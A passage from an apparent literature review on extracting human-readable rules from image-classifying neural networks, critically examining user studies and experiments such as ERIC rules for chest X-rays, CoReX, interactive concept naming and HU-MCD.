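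Papers on rule extraction usually measure how understandable rules are by the size of the rule set, and these results only partly support that measure. Longer rule sets took more time to use, but one new concept added about as much time as five or six more lines. This is a reason to count the different kernels in a rule set as well as the total number of literals.

### Layout and length

The layout of the rules also matters. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared ways of presenting a model for credit decisions. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules, and found tables the easiest to use. But Lage and colleagues cite an older study of games in which people preferred trees to tables, so no single layout is best for every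 task.

A 2016 comparison of layouts by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which Lage and colleagues also describe, bears more directly on rules over kernels. People described a model's behavior faster and more accurately when the model was a set of independent rules than when it was an ordered list. ERIC's rules are independent, while NeSyFOLD's form an ordered list. The study tested neither system's rules, so we can't conclude from it which system's rules people would understand better.

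Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, whose study found no preference for shorter rules, showed people pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities, or films. Most pairs had a short and a long rule that were about equally general, and people rated on a five-point scale which was more plausible. The researchers chose topics that people could understand but didn't know well enough to judge whether the rules were correct.

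Fürnkranz (2024) concludes in his slides on the study that there is "no evidence that shorter rules are better understood". This goes further than a study of plausibility allows, because a person might find a long rule more convincing and still make more mistakes with it. The result does show that researchers can't use people's preferences to justify measuring understandability by length.

Longer rules might also be more informative. In *Shorter Rules Are Better, Aren't They?* (2016), Stecher, Janssen and Fürnkranz compared methods that learn short, discriminative rules with methods that learn longer, characteristic ones. For one type of stroke, the usual method's rule used only the Barthel index, which measures how well patients manage everyday activities, and the level of fibrinogen, a protein involved in clotting. The alternative method's rule also included age, diastolic blood pressure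 and cholesterol. A doctor may well learn more about stroke patients from the longer rule, but the study compared algorithms and did not test readers.

In *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones*, Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh give an example in which longer rules are also more reliable. A short rule places countries smaller than 184,000 square kilometres in Europe and all others in South America. It classifies all six training countries correctly, but it puts Germany in South America and Uruguay in Europe. Beck and colleagues then write a longer rule for each continent, adding conditions on median age and carbon dioxide emissions, and assign each new country to the rule it matches best. Germany is too large for the European rule but meets its other two conditions, so it is now placed correctly. The longer rules classify all four test countries correctly.

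Beck and colleagues argue that the additional conditions also make the rules more interpretable, since readers learn from them that the two continents differ in more than the size of their countries. That is plausible for conditions such as age and emissions. The case for longer rules is much weaker when their conditions are hidden literals, because adding three kernels to a rule would mean the reader had three more patterns to learn before the rule became informative.

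### Definitions that a reader can use

The intermediate terms in these experiments had exact definitions that readers could apply. Someone who forgets what p1 means can look it up, find "father or mother", and check it against the family tree. Kernel 334 is defined just as exactly, but nobody can apply its definition by eye, so readers have to rely on the word "crowd" or a set of pictures.

Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments could compensate for difficult rules by spending more time on them. Extra time helps less when someone has misunderstood what a kernel responds to, because checking the rule again won't reveal the mistake. Difficulties that only slowed people down in these experiments could therefore make them less accurate when the rules use kernels.

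The students also already knew the concepts in Schmid and colleagues' programs, so they only had to recognize that p1 means "parent". The researchers left relations new to the reader for future work. Some kernels probably correspond to familiar things such as beds, but others, like kernel 269, may not.

Rules over kernels could in one respect be easier to read than the rules in these experiments. Participants had to learn a new meaning for "windy" that conflicted with its ordinary one, whereas people can understand "bed" immediately. A rule with well-chosen labels might therefore take very little time to read. But people would read a badly fitting label just as quickly and apply the wrong condition, so response time would be a poor measure of how well they understood the rule.

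Researchers could measure how much the lack of readable definitions affects people's use of the rules by giving three groups the same rules over kernels. For each new photograph, one group would get a list of the active kernels, another would get the photograph and the labels, and the third would get the photograph and exemplar images. All three would predict which class the rules assign to the photograph. If only the first group did well, the rules would be easy enough to follow, but their conditions would be hard to interpret.

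## Studies with clinicians and other users

People can approve of a rule or prefer one explanation to another without understanding the network any better, so researchers have to test understanding with a task that has right and wrong answers. The chest X-ray and CoReX studies below showed rules to experts but report only approval or preference. The other studies measured how well people recognise a network's concepts or agree about them, but used pictures instead of rules.

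### Rules for chest X-rays

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan and colleagues extracted rules from a VGG16 network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained the network with Elite BackProp on 400 frontal chest X-rays, half of them healthy, and used another 80 for validation. They then ran ERIC on the last convolutional layer and allowed each rule at most three literals.

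To label the kernels, the researchers trained a second network to find nine regions of the chest, such as the outline of the heart and the right collarbone. They gave a kernel a region's name if its active area overlapped that region closely enough in more than 70% of the training images. The remaining 81% of the layer's kernels matched no region, and the researchers called them uninterpretable. In this study, "uninterpretable" mostly means that a kernel isn't reliably active in one of the nine regions, not that somebody studied its exemplars and found no pattern.

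The first rule set used five kernels and included the rule ¬ET ∧ ¬PA → effusion. An experienced medical professional reviewed the kernels and could not connect PA, EV or OT to pleural effusion. PA had no region, and EV and OT both lie over the right collarbone. The researchers replaced these three with QT and AE, which cover the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter each lung. They considered a link between these regions and effusion plausible.

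In the table, sensitivity is the share of effusion cases that the rules detect, and specificity is the share of healthy X-rays that they classify as healthy.

| Rule set | Kernels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ET, QN, PA, EV, OT | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Revised after the review | ET, QN, QT, AE | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Revised, with OD instead of QN | ET, OD, QT, AE | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
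| Uninterpretable kernels only | Other kernels | 48.5% | 64.0% | Not reported |

These figures appear to come from the training images, because a specificity of 96.5% is exactly 193 of the 200 healthy training images, while no whole number of the 40 healthy validation images gives that percentage. If so, the rules might do worse on new patients. The differences between the first two rule sets are also tiny. The revised rules classify one more healthy X-ray correctly, and they disagree with the network on 12 images instead of 7.

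Ngan and colleagues also tested the network itself by muting kernels, which means setting their outputs to zero. The full network was 96.2% accurate. It was 94.3% accurate with only the kernels that have a region, and 93.0% with only the uninterpretable ones. The uninterpretable kernels as a group therefore contain nearly as much information as the others. The rules in the last row were right only 56% of the time because they used a few kernels from a much narrower group, those that matched a region in no more than five images.

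### What a region's name leaves out

Ngan and colleagues explain several classifications with the revised rules. Their examples use these four:

- ET ∧ ¬QN → healthy
- ¬ET ∧ QT ∧ AE → healthy
- ¬ET ∧ ¬QT → effusion
- ¬ET ∧ QT ∧ ¬AE → effusion

ET's region is the upper mediastinum, the area between the lungs, and QN's is the cardiac silhouette, the outline of the heart. With these names, the first rule becomes "upper mediastinum and not cardiac silhouette, therefore healthy". That makes no sense as a description of an X-ray, because every frontal chest X-ray shows both regions.

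The rule only makes sense to someone who knows what activates each kernel. ET, QT and AE tend to be active when the structures in their regions are clearly visible, which is a sign of health. QN tends to be active when something obscures the border of the heart, which is a sign of effusion. The names of the regions don't reveal this difference. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues make the same point about heatmaps, which show which parts of an image a model uses, when people also need to know what it detects there.

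Ngan and colleagues try to fill the gap with radiomics, a set of standard measurements of texture and brightness in medical images. They found that QN's norm rises as the joint entropy of the heart region falls. Joint entropy measures how irregular the brightness of neighbouring pixels is, so QN seems to respond to areas of uniform brightness, such as those that fluid produces when it hides the heart's border. This description is much more informative than the label "cardiac silhouette".

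The correlation is still weak evidence about what QN detects. QN separates healthy X-rays from effusion cases, so its norm would correlate with almost anything that effusion changes. Ngan and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble distinguishing the effects of similar texture measures. A stricter test would check whether the correlation holds among healthy X-rays alone.

The regions also need more scrutiny than one reviewer could give them. Fluid in a standing patient usually collects first in the costophrenic angles, the lowest outer corners of the lungs, where radiologists routinely look for it. None of the revised rules uses a kernel from those corners. When the researchers kept only the kernels for the corners and the collarbones, the network's accuracy was 54.8%. Few kernels may have received those labels, since the program that located the regions had trouble with the corners.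 Still, a doctor could approve rules about the heart and the hila without learning that the network may make little use of the most familiar sign of effusion.

The evidence for the hila is weaker than the reviewer's approval suggests. Two of the three medical references that support the revised rules are about effusion in patients with sarcoidosis, a disease that often enlarges the lymph nodes near the hila. One of those two references describes only six cases.

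### Several rule sets that fit equally well

The first three rule sets in the table reproduce the network's answers about equally well, although they use different kernels. The network's redundancy probably explains this. Ngan and colleagues muted up to 70% of its kernels at random without reducing its accuracy. Many kernels seem to carry the same information, so a decision tree can match the network's answers without using the kernels that the network relies on.

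Choosing the rules that make the most medical sense may therefore please readers without helping them understand the network better, and could even hide a fault in it. Ngan and colleagues mention that the collarbone kernels might help determine the patient's position when the X-ray was taken. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken in bed, so a network could learn to use position as a sign of illness. Nobody has shown that this network does so, but if it does, the review removed the only visible clue and replaced it with reassuring kernels over the lungs.

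Ngan and colleagues still let clinicians intervene because they want to build a system that radiologists trust and help to shape. Such a system could decide which X-rays need attention first. The revised rules, whose conditions are meaningful, perform about as well as the original ones. The team also recommends reviewing the rejected kernels, including those over the collarbone, as medical knowledge improves.

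Their muting experiments provide some evidence from the network itself. Muting all the uninterpretable kernels lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Also muting the kernels for any one of the four regions in the revised rules brought the total drop to at least 4.5 points, so each region accounts for at least 2.6. With only the kernels for the four regions active, the network was still 92.0% accurate, so these regions contain enough information for most classifications. This doesn't show that the unaltered network relies on them, because the uninterpretable kernels alone were enough for 93.0% accuracy.

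The case for intervention is convincing if the revised rules replace the network's last layers, but much weaker if a hospital keeps the original network, because the rejected kernels can still influence its answer. An engineer looking for faults should read the first rule set, where the collarbone kernels are the most suspicious.

The study also does not show whether the rules would help clinicians in practice. Ngan and colleagues built an interface that lets users swap kernels and see how the rules change, but they report no measurements of how well clinicians work with it. They cite a survey of 690 radiologists by the European Society of Radiology (2022), in which the main barriers to adopting AI were doubts about its added value and advertised performance, and fear of extra work. Only 25% of those who used AI to help interpret images said it reduced their workload. Studying kernels and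 rule sets would take more of clinicians' time, so it would have to improve their decisions enough to justify that time.

### CoReX and rules with spatial relations

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, describe CoReX, a system whose rules can also refer to where things are in an image. CoReX works backwards from the network's answer to calculate how much each kernel in the last convolutional layer contributed and which part of the image was responsible. It keeps the kernels that contributed most and records spatial relations between their areas, such as "above" or "right of". A rule learner then looks for rules that reproduce the network's answers. One rule classifies an image as a teapot instead of a vase if the spout is to the right of the handle. People supply words such as "spout" after looking at the relevant parts of example images.

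The problem of choosing among rule sets appears here too. One CoReX rule for recognising women in photographs referred to an artefact at the border of the image. When Finzel and colleagues prohibited the rule learner from using this condition, it found new rules that covered all the same examples except one outlier with the artefact, and fidelity was otherwise unchanged. The new rules look more sensible, but the network did not change and may still use the artefact.

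Finzel and colleagues suggest trying such a restriction in the rules first. To change the network's behaviour, they mask the kernel in the network, which affects every image. They also used masking to check whether the network depends on the kernels that appear in the rules. They first masked the kernels that were left out of rule learning because they contributed too little, and then also masked those in the rules. The table gives the network's F1 score on the training images, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect.

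| Task | Fidelity of the rules | F1 without the minor kernels | F1 without the kernels in the rules either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal faces or faces with rearranged features | 98.6% | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Women or men | 100% | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Teapots or vases | 99.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | 100% | 0.987 | 0.987 |

Fidelity is high for all four tasks, but the effect of masking varies widely. Without the kernels in the rules, the network could hardly recognise normal faces but still classified teapots perfectly. It may normally use the teapot kernels but have others that can replace them. Even so, masking shows a difference that fidelity doesn't, and researchers could use it to compare rule sets that fit equally well.

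### What bird experts preferred

For their human evaluation, Finzel and colleagues used a network that distinguishes similar birds. In one task, it separated Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows. In the other, it separated two pairs of blackbird species. Four people with experience in birdwatching, species identification or bird photography ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling the birds apart. They compared four kinds:

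- heatmaps that show the relevant parts of the image
- rules in ordinary language
- heatmaps and rules together
- official descriptions of the species

The experts ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone. The researchers conclude that combined explanations are more useful than either part alone. This is plausible, but a preference for more information is unsurprising, and four people are too few to show how common that preference is.

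The official descriptions ranked high even though they only explain how the species differ and contain no information about the network. The experts must therefore have been judging how much the explanations helped with identifying birds, so the ranking can't show that they understood the network better with CoReX. A rule that exposed a serious mistake in the network might rank last because it wouldn't help tell sparrows apart.

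The experts also disagreed a good deal. Finzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.70 for sparrows, but only 0.18 for blackbirds and 0.44 overall. By the standard they cite, anything below 0.67 is low. They take this to show that the rankings were not due to chance, which is reasonable for the sparrows but not for the blackbirds.

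### Agreement about what the pictures show

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked people to find the concepts themselves, whereas the experts in the CoReX study judged finished explanations. They attached a small network to a bird classifier to reduce the 4,096 numbers in one of the classifier's hidden layers to five hidden units per species, with almost no loss of accuracy. For each photograph, they made heatmaps of the areas that activated the most important units. Five people then sorted the heatmaps for 12 species into groups that made sense to them and named the groups. They saw the heatmaps for one species at a time and were not shown which unit had produced each one.

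In most species, participants left about 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. They mostly agreed on which ones to leave out. The most common outcome was that all five named a heatmap, and the second most common was that none did. Some unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the photograph or an unclear part of the background. Others were understandable but too unusual to form a group. Most participants named every important unit in fewer than half of the photographs.

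To compare two people's groups, the researchers matched them by the heatmaps they had in common. Suppose two people sort the same 100 heatmaps as follows:

| First person | Second person | Heatmaps in common |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | Open wing | 30 |
| Wing | Closed wing | 30 |
| Head | Head | 40 |

If each group can have only one partner, "wing" matches just one of the second person's wing groups, and agreement is 0.70. If a group can match several smaller ones, agreement is 1. In the study, average agreement was 0.78 by the first method and 0.91 by the second.

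Hamidi-Haines and colleagues are therefore right that people found similar patterns, though the scores overstate the agreement somewhat. The scores include only heatmaps that both people named, which were on average 79% of those that at least one named. Counting the rest as disagreements would reduce the score of 0.78 to about 0.62. Some agreement would also arise by chance, because people used only a few groups per species. Two people who each sorted heatmaps at random into two equal groups would score about 0.5.

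People agreed less about names than about groups. What one person called "eye", another could call "head and wing". The names were often loosely compatible, with one describing part of the other, but how often they matched exactly varied widely. The researchers conclude that the words "should not be trusted" to mean exactly the same thing to different people. The same caution applies to rule extraction papers in which one person or a small team chooses a word for each kernel.

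The results also cast doubt on giving each hidden unit a single name. Depending on the species, only 37% to 77% of the named heatmaps belonged to the most common group for their unit. One label per unit would have been wrong for many photographs, even among those whose heatmaps people could name. The researchers avoid this problem by naming each heatmap separately, but this requires someone to look at every image.

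Participants judged pictures, and the resulting explanations are lists of names rather than rules. These lists might still make an engineer doubt that the classifier is reliable. For example, one person's names gave "eye" as the only important concept for 88% of the photographs of black-capped vireos. *User‐guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi‐Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up user study of the same approach, in which participants again showed significant agreement, this time across two recognition tasks.

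### Matching image regions to concepts

The HU-MCD study by Grobrügge and colleagues comes closest to measuring understanding, because its participants could give wrong answers. HU-MCD uses the Segment Anything Model to divide photographs into regions such as wheels or patches of sky. HU-MCD then groups regions that produce similar activity in one of the network's hidden layers and treats each group as a concept. Unlike a kernel, a concept can combine the outputs of many detectors.

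The researchers recruited 41 people online. Each person answered 15 questions, five each for HU-MCD and two older methods, ACE and MCD. In each question, participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and had to match that region to one of five concepts, each represented by example pictures. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people said they recognised | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept |
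|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49 |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39 |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41 |

Each of the 41 participants answered five questions, so the first column corresponds to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205. Picking one concept at random would be right 20% of the time. Participants could pick up to three concepts, which may have raised all three scores, but they had this option with every method. HU-MCD's advantage is therefore large and statistically significant.

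With MCD, as with DINOv2's features, people's impressions poorly reflected their performance. They said they recognised about half of MCD's concepts, more than they did for ACE, but they matched regions to concepts less accurately than with ACE. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that many of MCD's concepts for a class looked alike, so people could recognise each one but not tell it from the others. A reader of a NeSyFOLD rule with "cabinet2" and "not cabinet4" has the same difficulty.

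Participants may have found HU-MCD's concepts easier to recognise partly because of the program that divides up the photographs. Its developers trained it on outlines drawn by people, so it tends to pick out things that people recognise, whether or not the network responds to them. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore also tested whether the network relies on the concepts. When they hid the most important concepts first, the network's accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with the other methods, so HU-MCD's concepts were also better guides to what the network relied on.

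Such concepts could serve as conditions in rules, but the study doesn't show how well people would understand those rules. Participants matched regions that the program had already highlighted, so they never had to decide whether a concept was present in a whole photograph or strong enough to pass a threshold. They also didn't predict how the network would classify the image, which they would need to do to show they understood how it uses the concepts.
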